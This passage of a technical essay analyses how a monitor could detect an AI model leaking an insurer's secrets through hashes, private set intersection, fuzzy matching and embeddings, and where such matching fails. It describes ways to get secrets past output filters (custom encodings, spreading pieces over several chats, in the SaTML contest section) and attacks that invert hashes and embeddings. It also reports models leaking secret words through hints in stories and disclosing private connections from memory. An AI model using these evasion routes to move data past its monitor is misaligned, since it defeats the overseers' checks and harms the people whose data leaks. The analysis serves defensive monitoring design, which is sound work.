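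The owner can abuse the protocol too. If the owner learns the matches, a dishonest manager at the insurer could add a union organiser's name to the list and learn whether the assistant mentions it in answers to staff. An outside vendor running the monitor would see only one more blinded value.

As with any exact match, a monitor that learns which window matched also learns the secret, and repeated runs reveal more than a single run. If a company's name doesn't match on Monday but does on Tuesday, the monitor's operator can infer that the insurer added it in between, perhaps because of a planned merger. The operator can also save old answers and check them again whenever the list changes. If the owner keeps the same exponent, the operator can see which blinded entries are new. Pal and colleagues suggest changing the key with each update, which hides which entries are new but doesn't stop the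 operator from rechecking old answers.

The owner's server must also take part in every check, because its involvement prevents offline guessing. When the server is down, the monitor has to either hold back every answer or let them all through unchecked.

### Every answer, or an audit afterwards?

Exact PSI is fast enough to check every answer if the monitor downloads the blinded list in advance. The owner then only has to process the answer's windows, which takes about 34 milliseconds, as with an OPRF, plus the network delay. Most users wouldn't notice the wait.

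Fuzzy PSI is better suited to audits. A million answers a month is about 33,000 a day. If the insurer turned each answer into one point with up to 16 coordinates, it could compare a day's answers with 65,536 secrets in under a minute on a fast link. But one point for a whole answer could easily miss a single leaked sentence. With one point for each of the 500 windows, the same audit would take between half an hour and two hours and send more than 100 gigabytes, and overlapping windows would probably violate the separation assumption. An overnight audit would find a leaked diagnosis only after someone had read it, but the insurer could still notify the customer and restrict the assistant's access to the file.

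## Can a digest recognise a reworded secret and still hide it?

Exact matching detects a leak only if the model repeats at least part of the secret word for word. If the claim file records that a customer "reported two earlier seizures while driving" and the assistant writes that she has twice had a fit at the wheel, the two texts share no window. To catch this leak, the monitor needs a digest that stays much the same when the wording changes.

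Recognising a reworded secret conflicts with what makes a cryptographic hash safe to store. Changing one letter of the input changes the whole output of SHA-256, so a thief whose guess is nearly right learns only that it is wrong. A similarity hash has to give close outputs for close inputs to recognise rewording, which lets a thief see when a guess is nearly right and improve it.

### MinHash and SimHash

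MinHash compares two texts as sets of words. Take these two sentences:

- Claimant reported two earlier seizures while driving.
- Claimant described two earlier seizures while driving.

The two sentences share six words and contain eight different words between them, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. To estimate this without storing the first sentence, the owner applies a hash function to each of its words and keeps only the smallest output. The monitor does the same with the second sentence. Each of the eight words is equally likely to have the smallest output. The owner and monitor keep the same value if that word is one of the six shared ones, and different values if it is "reported" or "described", so their values agree with probability 0.75. They repeat this with 100 hash functions, and the proportion of values that agree estimates the similarity, usually to within about 0.04.

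Each stored value is the hash of a single word, though, and a thief can guess single words. Testing a 50,000-word dictionary against all 100 functions takes five million hashes, or half a millisecond at ten billion hashes a second. The sentence has only seven words, so each one almost certainly supplies at least one of the 100 values, and the thief recovers all seven, though not their order. The owner could instead hash groups of words, which are harder to guess, but a reworded sentence would then match less well.

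SimHash starts from a list of numbers that describes the text, such as how often each word occurs, and treats the list as a point in space. The owner chooses random planes through the origin and stores one bit for each plane to record which side the point is on. If the lines from the origin to two points form an angle of θ degrees, the points' bits for any given plane differ with probability θ/180.

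In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) attacked two systems that relied on such hashes for privacy. The first, Google's FLoC proposal for targeted advertising, applied SimHash to people's browsing histories. Using only the hashes and a generative neural network, the researchers reconstructed at least 10% of the browsing history of 30% of users. The second applied MinHash to data about mobile phone users, and the researchers could narrow a user's movements to a tenth of the possible area on average.

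### Matching by meaning

Comparing embeddings can help with "a fit at the wheel", where counting shared words doesn't. An embedding is a list of numbers that, read as an arrow from the origin, usually has length 1. To get the cosine similarity of two such lists, the monitor multiplies them position by position and adds the results. The similarity is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones.

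If each embedding had only two numbers, the secret sentence in the claim file might become (0.8, 0.6) and the reworded one (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A sentence about a parking fine might become (−0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0 with the secret. If the owner sets the threshold at 0.9, the monitor flags the reworded sentence and passes the one about the parking fine. Real embeddings work the same way but have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

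### What a tolerance costs

Accepting near matches makes guessing easier, however the owner stores the digest. Fuller, Reyzin and Smith, in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, measure by how much. They study secrets that a system reads slightly differently each time, such as an iris scan. Let W be the secret, drawn with probabilities that the attacker knows, and let B_t(w′) be the set of all values within distance t of a guess w′. If the system accepts every input within distance t of the secret, the attacker's best single guess succeeds with probability

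max over w′ of Pr[W ∈ B_t(w′)].

Fuller and colleagues call the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability the fuzzy min-entropy. At 20 bits, the best single guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

Suppose the secret is a random 40-bit string and the monitor accepts up to five wrong bits. The number of accepted strings is the number of ways to choose zero to five wrong bits out of 40:

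1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 + 91,390 + 658,008 = 760,099.

One guess therefore succeeds with probability 760,099/2^40, or about one in 1.4 million, and the secret's protection falls from 40 bits to about 20.5. At ten billion tests a second, a thief would need 55 seconds on average to guess the exact string but less than a fifth of a millisecond to find an accepted one.

An accepted string may still have five wrong bits, but the thief can correct them with at most 80 tests. Starting from the accepted string, the thief flips one bit after another until the monitor first rejects the result, which must have exactly six wrong bits. The thief then takes each of the 40 bits of the rejected string in turn, flips it, tests the result, and flips the bit back. If the monitor accepts the string with one bit flipped, that bit was wrong.

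Listing variants of a secret, as SecureDNA does with mutants, also makes the secret easier to guess. Accepting the 81 variants of each ID number that differ from it by one digit would remove 6.4 of the 30 bits an attacker has to guess.

Tolerating rewording makes the biggest difference when the secret is a fact. A thief trying to confirm a diagnosis from a SHA-256 hash of a sentence in the case notes would have to guess the exact sentence. If the monitor accepts any wording, the thief only has to try one sentence per diagnosis. If a fifth of the drivers whose claims go to medical review have epilepsy, guessing epilepsy first succeeds with probability 0.2, which amounts to 2.3 bits of fuzzy min-entropy.

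For a random string, the loss is the logarithm of the number of accepted inputs. That formula can be far too pessimistic for other secrets. One estimate puts the entropy of an iris scan at 249 bits, and a scanner that tolerates 205 wrong bits out of 2,048 accepts roughly 2^1000 strings around each iris. The formula would subtract 1,000 from 249, which implies that an iris offers no protection. But Fuller and colleagues point out that the closest two different irises on record differ in 548 bits, so a guess close to one person's iris is unlikely to be close to anyone else's. Most of the accepted strings don't correspond to a real iris, so they don't help a thief.

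### Why a distance reveals more than a yes or no

In the 40-bit example, the thief learned only whether the monitor accepted each guess, and needed about 1.4 million guesses to get the first acceptance. If the monitor's software also shows how many bits are wrong, the thief can skip that search. The thief submits any string, notes the number of wrong bits, and then flips one bit at a time. Whenever the number falls, the flipped bit was wrong. This takes 41 tests. *Exploit the Leak* (2023), a study of biometric matching, calls this a hill-climbing attack, because each step brings the thief closer to the target.

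Distances reveal embeddings just as efficiently. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, consider face-recognition systems that keep each person's embedding encrypted even while comparing it with a new one. The attacker can't decrypt anything but can submit any list of numbers for comparison. If the hidden embedding is f and the attacker submits q, the system returns the similarity

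c = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + f_d q_d.

The attacker knows c and q, so each reply gives one linear equation in the d unknown numbers, and d replies are enough to solve for all of them. An embedding of 1,536 numbers takes 1,536 queries. If the system returns squared distances instead, the attacker needs one more query, because one equation is used to cancel the squared terms in the others.

Rahimi and colleagues also recover the embedding when the system answers only "accept" or "reject":

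1. The attacker submits embeddings of different faces until the system accepts one by mistake. If it wrongly accepts one face in a million, this takes about a million attempts.
2. From the accepted point, the attacker moves in a random direction to a point that the system rejects, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and halves the gap. This locates the boundary between acceptance and rejection.
3. Every point on the boundary has a similarity with f that equals the system's threshold, so it supplies one equation.
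4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are d equations, then solves them.

With 1,536 numbers and 20 halvings for each boundary point, steps 2 to 4 take about 31,000 queries. The first step therefore takes most of the queries. In experiments, Rahimi and colleagues cut the number of queries by more than 80% by using a generative model of faces to supply likelier guesses.

The attack works however the stored embedding is protected, so encrypting embeddings or comparing them through fuzzy PSI doesn't prevent it. Someone who hijacked the insurer's monitor would need about a million comparisons, and a vendor that checks a million answers a day already makes that many. In face recognition, the attacker chooses which account to compare a face with, but a monitor compares each answer with its whole list. If the hijacker can't see which secret matched, it is harder to collect equations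 for any one of them.

### Fuzzy extractors

Cryptographers have built digests that tolerate errors and protect the secret as well, or nearly as well, as the fuzzy min-entropy allows. A fuzzy extractor turns a secret into a key and a helper value. Anyone who has the helper and an input within distance t of the secret can recompute the key. To everyone else the key looks random, even if they have the helper and unlimited computing power. The monitor could store the helper with a hash of the key.

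A common way to build one is with an error-correcting code. Suppose the secret is 101 110 and the code repeats every bit three times. The owner picks two random bits as the key, say 1 and 0, and encodes them as 111 000. The helper is 010 110, the XOR of the secret and the encoded key, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. Later the monitor reads 100 110, which has one wrong bit. The XOR of this and the helper is 110 000. A majority vote in each group of three gives 111 000, so the monitor recovers the key, 1 and 0.

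A thief who reads the helper learns that the first three bits of the secret are either 101 or 010 and that the last three are either 110 or 001. To correct one error in each group, the helper reveals four of the secret's six bits of information, and the remaining two are the key. Better codes reveal less for the same error tolerance, but Fuller and colleagues show that no fuzzy extractor's key can be longer than the secret's fuzzy min-entropy.

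They also show that enough fuzzy min-entropy guarantees that a secure extractor exists if the designer knows the exact probability of every possible secret, although their construction may take impractically long to run. If the designer knows only roughly what the secrets look like, a secure extractor may not exist. For some families of probability distributions, no single extractor is secure for every distribution in the family, even though each has plenty of fuzzy min-entropy. An extractor that only has to resist attackers with limited computing power could cover almost all cases, but the known construction requires heavy and disputed tools similar to those for obfuscating programs in general.

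The standard constructions cover three kinds of distance. Hamming distance counts the positions where two equal-length strings differ, which suits iris scans. Set difference counts the items that appear in only one of two sets, and could compare sentences as sets of words. Edit distance counts insertions and deletions, which suits mistyped names. None of them measures whether two sentences mean the same thing.

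Fuzzy extractors have the same problem as separate salts. Each secret has its own helper, so with a million secrets the monitor would have to try a million helpers on every string. If the insurer gives several vendors helpers for the same secret, the design must stay secure when a thief collects more than one of them. *Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions* (Canetti, Fuller and colleagues, 2016) addresses this case.

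### Property-preserving hashes

A property-preserving hash compresses each input separately. Anyone with the hashes of two inputs can check a chosen property, such as whether the inputs' Hamming distance is below a threshold. Unlike a fuzzy extractor, it doesn't produce a key.

MinHash and SimHash already do something similar, but they are right only with high probability, and that probability assumes nobody chose the inputs to fool them. *Privacy-Preserving Hamming Distance Computation with Property-Preserving Hashing* (2025) describes such techniques as "fragile under adversarial manipulation". Robust property-preserving hashes give the right answer even if an attacker picks both inputs after seeing the hash function (Fleischhacker and Simkin, *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More*). Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin build one for Hamming distance on better-established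 mathematical assumptions in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance from Standard Assumptions*.

This kind of robustness would stop someone from designing an input that the hash misjudges. It doesn't guarantee secrecy, because a thief with the stored hash can still hash any guess and check whether the guess is close to the secret. Hamming distance is also a poor measure of similarity between texts. Adding one letter at the start of a sentence shifts all the others, so nearly every position differs even though a reader would hardly notice.

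### Image hashes

Similarity hashes have been used longest on pictures. Online platforms compare uploads with lists of hashes of known child abuse images, so that they don't have to keep or exchange the images. The most widely used function is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, introduced in 2009, which reduces a picture to 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes these numbers only slightly. Microsoft has said that a PhotoDNA hash is "not reversible" and can't be used to recreate an image.

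In 2021, the computer scientist Anish Athalye tested that claim in *Inverting PhotoDNA*. Athalye used a leaked copy of the software to hash a large collection of pictures, then trained a neural network to produce a picture from its hash. The resulting pictures were 100 pixels wide, about as good as a thumbnail, and showed recognisable faces and body shapes. Athalye chose most of the published examples for their quality but included five random ones. The training pictures also affected the results, and a network trained only on celebrity portraits tended to produce faces whatever the original picture showed.

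In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to four functions: PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ, Apple's NeuralHash and the simpler aHash. Training a network took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015 and used only 1,000 pictures. The reconstructed portraits weren't exact, but they showed hair colour, hair length and face shape. Even NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes leaked some of these features.

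PDQ was a practical choice because it is already in use. Take It Down, a service that helps people remove intimate pictures taken when they were under 18, computes a PDQ hash on the user's own device and shares only the hash with platforms. It received about 89,000 hashes in 2023 and tells users that nobody can recreate the pictures from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues conclude that services should protect the hashes almost as carefully as the pictures.

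Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tried to reverse PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, and had some success with PhotoDNA on faces and handwritten digits but failed on a varied collection of pictures. They say that even the reconstructed faces weren't good enough to identify anyone, and that flipping a random tenth of the hash's bits made the reconstructions much worse. They attribute the success with faces to portraits looking alike, which lets a network produce a plausible face without learning much from the hash.

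That criticism of the portrait tests is fair, but it doesn't make hashes safe in general. A thief usually knows what kind of data a list contains and can train a model on similar examples. The insurer's claim files resemble one another at least as much as portraits do.

Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, then worked out a mathematical description that gave the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test pictures, so they no longer needed a network trained on examples. The function is piecewise linear, which means that over small ranges each number in the hash is a weighted sum of pixel values. Standard optimisation methods can therefore search for a picture with a given hash. Linearity also made Rabin fingerprints easy to reverse. The 144 numbers in a PhotoDNA hash determine far less than the whole picture, but Deryck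 and colleagues recovered rough shapes, which they say disproves the claim that the hash is irreversible.

The same methods produce false matches. Deryck and colleagues could alter a harmless picture so that its hash exactly matched a different picture's, and alter a listed picture so that its hash no longer matched. Their attacks succeeded nearly every time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of them work on the version now in use. An attacker who stole the digests could therefore use them to flood a monitor with false alarms as well as to look for the secrets.

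False matches also happen without an attacker. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports several pairs of different faces with identical NeuralHash values among about 65,000 portraits. A random 96-bit hash would need around 2^48 pictures to produce one such pair. The paper also reports close PhotoDNA matches after 25,000 to 131,000 pictures, depending on the threshold. The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. The paper traces this figure to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's creators, which doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

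Because 65,000 portraits form about two billion pairs, these results don't mean that one portrait in 65,000 is a false match. But at the same rate per pair, a service that compares each new portrait with a million stored ones would wrongly flag at least one new portrait in about 2,000. Apple planned to act only after an account produced several matches, and it later withdrew the scheme. It told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their NeuralHash results.

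*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues) notes that providers already keep their hash databases under tight security, often because of legal agreements, which reduces the risk of someone recovering pictures from them. The insurer would have to do the same, so its digests would need nearly as much protection as the original list.

### Getting text back from embeddings

Text embeddings are at least as revealing. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which reconstructs a text from its embedding in four steps:

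1. A first language model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, produces an initial guess.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess with the same embedding model that the target used.
3. A second language model looks at the guess and the difference between the two embeddings, then writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings stop getting closer.

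Vec2text is the same hill-climbing attack, applied to sentences instead of bits. In its best test, it exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts, which are around two dozen words long.

Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and got 94% in the same test. The initial guesses were never exactly right, so exact recovery depended on the correction steps. It also depended heavily on text length. With another embedding model and texts of about 81 tokens, exact recovery fell to 8%, which matches the original result. A version trained on long texts also did badly on short ones.

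They then tried passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. Even without training on passwords, one version of vec2text recovered 36% of easy ones such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The other version recovered none. An embedding is therefore a risky digest for a password or an ID number, and an unnecessary one, since exact matching already works well for both.

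A single embedding of a long claim file is hard to turn back into text, but a reworded sentence from the file may not be close to it. If the insurer embeds each sentence separately, the monitor can recognise the reworded sentence, but the digests are easier to turn back into text because vec2text works best on texts of roughly that length.

#### Attacks without training

Vec2text needs a large collection of texts with their embeddings and takes days to train. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes two later attacks that avoid this, ZSInvert and Zero2Text. Both use an ordinary language model to generate candidate sentences, embed them and keep those closest to the target embedding. ZSInvert then has the model paraphrase and correct the best candidates, while Zero2Text gradually learns to translate between the target model's embeddings and those of a model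 that the attacker runs.

Raelijohn and colleagues report that every attack they surveyed needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Keeping the model's identity secret would offer little protection. They show that someone who can only query a document search system can often tell from the documents it returns which of several known embedding models it uses. A thief who copies the insurer's monitor doesn't have to work out which model it uses, because the monitor must embed every answer and so includes the model or the login details for it.

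A thief who has the embedding model and wants only one fact doesn't need to reconstruct the original text. To learn a customer's diagnosis, the thief could embed 1,000 sentences like "The customer has epilepsy", one for each condition, and see which comes closest to a stored embedding.

#### Commercial models in November 2026

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested vec2text on current commercial embeddings from OpenAI and Mistral, and on GTR-base, an older open model. The tests used 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five correction steps. The table shows how many texts vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and spaces at the ends.

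| Kind of text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General prompts | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| General prompts, reworded | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The 47.4% is the most alarming figure for the insurer, but it comes from prompts that people might type into a chatbot, not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes selected these prompts with keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital". Many start with familiar phrases like "What are the symptoms of", so a language model could fill in part of the text without much help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack without the embedding to measure this effect. They also didn't count how often it recovered names, numbers or diagnoses, and they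 trained each attack only once.

Other features of the test make the attack look weaker than it could be. The attack used only five correction steps, while the 94% result in the 2025 study used 50 steps and a wider search. A thief also doesn't need every word. On a scale of 0 to 100 that compares words in context, the reconstructed prose scored above 87 on average for every model. But a reconstruction that changed "epilepsy" to "asthma" might score well and still give the thief the wrong diagnosis.

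### Adding noise

The owner can make an embedding harder to reverse by adding a small random amount to each of its numbers before storing it. Seputis and colleagues confirmed that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 defeats vec2text while hardly affecting searches for similar documents. Rounding each number to eight bits also lowered the reconstruction score, which measures overlapping runs of words on a scale of 0 to 100. The score fell from 59 to 19 on one collection of documents, without reducing search quality, but only from 36 to 27 on another.

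Both tests used an attack that did not account for the defence. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built one that does. Embeddings of real sentences occupy only a small part of the embedding space, and noise moves them out of it. Wang and colleagues trained a network on only noisy examples to move the embeddings back before reconstruction. At the usual noise level, their attack's reconstruction score was about two and a half times that of vec2text.

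They assumed that the attacker never sees a clean embedding, even of the attacker's own guesses. For an embedding of 768 numbers with length 1, adding noise of 0.01 to each number moves the stored point by about 0.28. If the guess is noisy as well, the error rises to about 0.39. A thief who has copied the insurer's monitor can embed guesses without noise, and so faces only the error of 0.28.

More noise protects embeddings better but makes them less useful. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) measured this trade-off on four tasks in which a program sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Without protection, the program sorted 86% to 98.5% of texts correctly, and vec2text recovered between 32% and 84% of the texts exactly. Noise of 0.1 stopped nearly all exact recovery but cut accuracy to between 63% and 73%. The paper's own method, which learns in which direction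 to move each embedding, kept accuracy between 74.5% and 79%. The paper tested this method against vec2text, but not against an attacker who trains on the protected embeddings.

A monitor can tolerate less noise than these tasks suggest, because it compares every sentence with the whole list. Noise with a standard deviation of σ changes the similarity between an answer and a stored secret by a random amount, typically about σ, however many numbers the embedding has. Across a million secrets, the largest upward error is nearly five times σ. If σ is 0.01, that error is about 0.05, and the insurer can allow for it by raising its threshold slightly. If σ is 0.1, the error is nearly 0.5, so a harmless sentence with a similarity of 0.5 to most of the secrets would often appear to match one almost perfectly.

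## Which leaks does matching miss?

A monitor that looks for exact matches misses a leak when the answer changes the secret enough that no window matches. A few misplaced spaces can cause this, and an answer can also reveal a secret without containing any part of it. Some of these changes happen in ordinary use, while others happen only when someone is trying to get the secret past the monitor.

### Near copies

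In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that couldn't miss an exact copy and found that near copies still got through. They used the GPT-Neo language models, which were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text. A Bloom filter holding every ten-token run in the Pile would take up 40.5 gigabytes. Models are most likely to memorise repeated text, so the researchers kept only repeated runs, which took up 1.6 gigabytes.

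As the model writes, the filter blocks any token that would complete a stored run and the model has to choose another, so no stored run can appear in the output. But the models often continued the same passage with misspellings, altered punctuation or spacing, or "&" for "and", although nobody had asked them to disguise anything. Changing every tenth token of a 50-token passage breaks all 41 of its ten-token runs and leaves 90% of the tokens unchanged.

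This design encourages near copies because the model has to continue with its next choice of token, whereas the insurer's monitor would block the answer. However, Ippolito and colleagues saw the same problem in GitHub's code assistant Copilot, which can discard suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. Copilot sometimes reproduced widely copied text with different capitalisation or spacing, or with small mistakes, and the filter missed it. The filter also failed when users wrote in a different style, for instance with variable names in another language, because Copilot carried that style into the copied code.

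Earlier studies counted only exact copies. Ippolito and colleagues also counted close copies and found up to twice as much memorised text. They measured closeness with BLEU, a score based on overlapping runs of words, and warned that people might not regard every passage above their threshold as a copy.

Counting only exact matches also misses many near-copies in newer models. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original text. The model's most likely continuation was exact for 0.61% of passages and within five token edits for 1.62%. Since models usually choose tokens partly at random, they also counted passages that the model would reproduce at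 least once in a thousand attempts. This raised the figures to 1.42% for exact matches and at least 2.57% for matches within five edits.

Llama 2 70B could reproduce 4,324 passages from *The Great Gatsby*, but 1,606 of them came out often enough to count only when near copies were included. The model could not have produced the exact text of 1,289 of these with the settings used. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a larger gap for Google's open models, with about 24 times as much approximate memorisation as exact. It also reports much less memorisation overall than in earlier models, and no personal information in the memorised output.

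A monitor can close much of this gap. Typical changes in the *Gatsby* passages were spaces around punctuation marks, which a monitor removes when it normalises the text. Shorter windows help with the rest, though they also cause more false alarms. Five edits divide a 50-token passage into at most six unbroken pieces, and one of them must have eight or more tokens, so a monitor with eight-token windows would still find a match.

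Near copies matter for accidental leaks because models repeat training text even when users aren't trying to extract it. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found word-for-word web text in answers to ordinary requests and in real conversations, with three to ten times more overlap in expository writing than in creative writing. Long passages were rare. Someone who asks for a long text may get much more. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained about 77% of a Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, nearly word for word, without bypassing any safeguards.

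All of these studies concern text that models memorised in training. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect a model, can reduce this, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation in a model trained with it. It doesn't protect the insurer's claim files, because the assistant reads those when it answers a question. The assistant has the exact wording available at that point, so misremembered words are less of a concern than deliberate summarising.

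### Rewording and translation

Summarising is a large part of the assistant's job, so paraphrase is probably the most common way it accidentally leaks a document without triggering an exact match. Embeddings can recognise some of these leaks, with the drawback described in the previous section. Researchers who study memorisation use them for the same reason. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) counts a training example as memorised if its embedding similarity to the model's output is at least 0.95, even if the wording differs.

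Translation leaves no window of ordinary prose for the monitor to match, and it can also happen innocently. If a customer's file is in English and an employee asks about it in Spanish, the assistant will answer in Spanish. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) examines whether personal data that a model memorised in one language can be recovered in another. Its hypothesis is that a strict translation stays closer to the model's internal representation of a fact than a loose paraphrase in the original language. If that is right, changing the language removes most of the text that the monitor could match but gives the owner little protection against the leak.

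However, ID numbers, e-mail addresses and access keys are the same in every language, so exact matching still works for them. Dates need more care because 05-06-1980 means May 6 in American usage and June 5 in British usage. The owner can store both forms.

### Encoding

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tested how well text filters work against people trying to evade them. Each defending team had to protect a random six-character secret in the instructions of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, 2024). A team could add its own instructions, a program to edit the output and a language model to check it. The organisers rejected defences that made the model less useful for other questions, and accepted 44.

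The winning teams' programs went well beyond exact matching:

- Hestia's removed the secret even if its capitalisation had changed or characters were missing. It then put the whole answer in capitals, and a language model restored normal capitalisation.
- RSLLM's also changed the capitalisation of the output, and removed the secret when the model gave it letter by letter.
- WreckTheLine's removed the secret and versions of it in common computer encodings, such as base64 and hexadecimal.

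Attackers held 137,063 chats with the defended models and obtained the secret in 5,461 of them, or 4%. They broke every defence at least once. Those who beat the filters generally got the model to express the secret's characters in a form the filter's designers hadn't anticipated. Longer conversations succeeded more often: the attacker sent four or more messages in 15% of successful chats, compared with about 6% of the others.

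A secret has to escape only once, so even a success rate as low as 4% per chat matters, though the contest's models are now old. The defenders' filters held the secret in plain text, so they could compare it with the output in any way. A monitor with only a hash would miss everything those filters missed. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be harder still for larger or less clearly defined secrets, such as other customers' data.

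The insurer can handle standard encodings without storing anything extra. The monitor decodes any base64 it finds in an answer, then hashes the result as usual. This helps even when nobody is attacking the system, because some configuration files store keys in base64 and the assistant might paste an encoded key into an answer.

Matching misses secrets written in a code that the user invented. If each digit stands for another digit, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible codes. A monitor that checked for all of them would flag nearly every nine-digit number, because almost any such number is a coded version of some customer's number. An assistant is very unlikely to use a private code by accident, so this gap matters mainly when someone is deliberately extracting data.

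### Secrets in pieces

Matching also misses a secret spread over several answers. If one answer contains the first five digits of an ID number and the next contains the last four, neither has a nine-digit string to look up. The monitor could keep recent answers and check them together, but this fails if the pieces arrive out of order or in separate conversations. Debenedetti and colleagues found a few cases in which attackers had collected a secret over several chats.

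Some secrets start out as separate facts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, and in another conversation mentions the code used to book it. Later the assistant reads a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they show that the user is going to counselling there on that date. The assistant might reveal this in a packing list for the trip.

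In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MemJoin from 288 invented cases of this kind. They tested six memory systems, which store notes from an assistant's past conversations and retrieve them for later tasks. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answers for all six and was told not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. The model attempted each task three times, and a case counted as a disclosure if at least two answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

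Depending on the memory system, the assistant disclosed the connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. With the full text of the earlier conversations it did so in 22.9%, and with no history it never did. Other models given the same retrieved notes disclosed it in 0.7% to 20.1% of cases. Language models graded the answers, and the researchers haven't yet systematically checked the grades against human judgements. These disclosures were accidental, since nobody asked for the sensitive fact and the task didn't require it.

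The owner has no string to hash here, because no record contains the connection between the date, the code and the clinic's name. Hashing the three separately would flag many harmless answers. Exact data match can require several fields to appear together, but only if they are already in one record. The owner could search the notes for sensitive combinations and add each one to the list, but a thousand notes contain about 166 million groups of three, and every new note adds more.

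Yang and colleagues also showed that the links between notes affect disclosure separately from the facts in them. In 207 cases, they replaced the shared names and identifiers that linked the notes but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system, A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another, MemGPT. A monitor that searched the notes for those three values would have found them both before and after the replacement.

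### Hints in a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether a model can keep a secret from affecting what it writes. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. In a separate test, the reader saw one story and had 20 attempts to name the word.

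| Model | Right story picked, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story picked, writer told to avoid anything associated with it | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
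| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

No story contained its secret word. When the word was "violin", one model wrote about a stringed instrument and its bow, and when it was "lighthouse", another described a spiral staircase and a great lens. A monitor with a hash of the word would have flagged none of the stories.

The low figures in the third column still indicate leaks under the stronger instruction, because a reader who learned nothing from the stories would score 50%. At 9%, the reader is nearly always wrong, and anyone who knows this can reverse its choice. The models wrote about things as remote from the secret as possible, so a model hiding "patience" wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding. When told to avoid its secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse". Someone who had read the others could have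 worked out the word from the missing lighthouse.

The effect depends on how much freedom the model has. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays revealed the word reliably for only one of the five models tested. Single-word secrets and short stories also differ greatly from insurance work, where the question largely determines what the answer is about. An embedding might catch the violin story, but it would also flag harmless stories about music and would be unlikely to connect broken plates with patience.

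### Patterns in harmless answers

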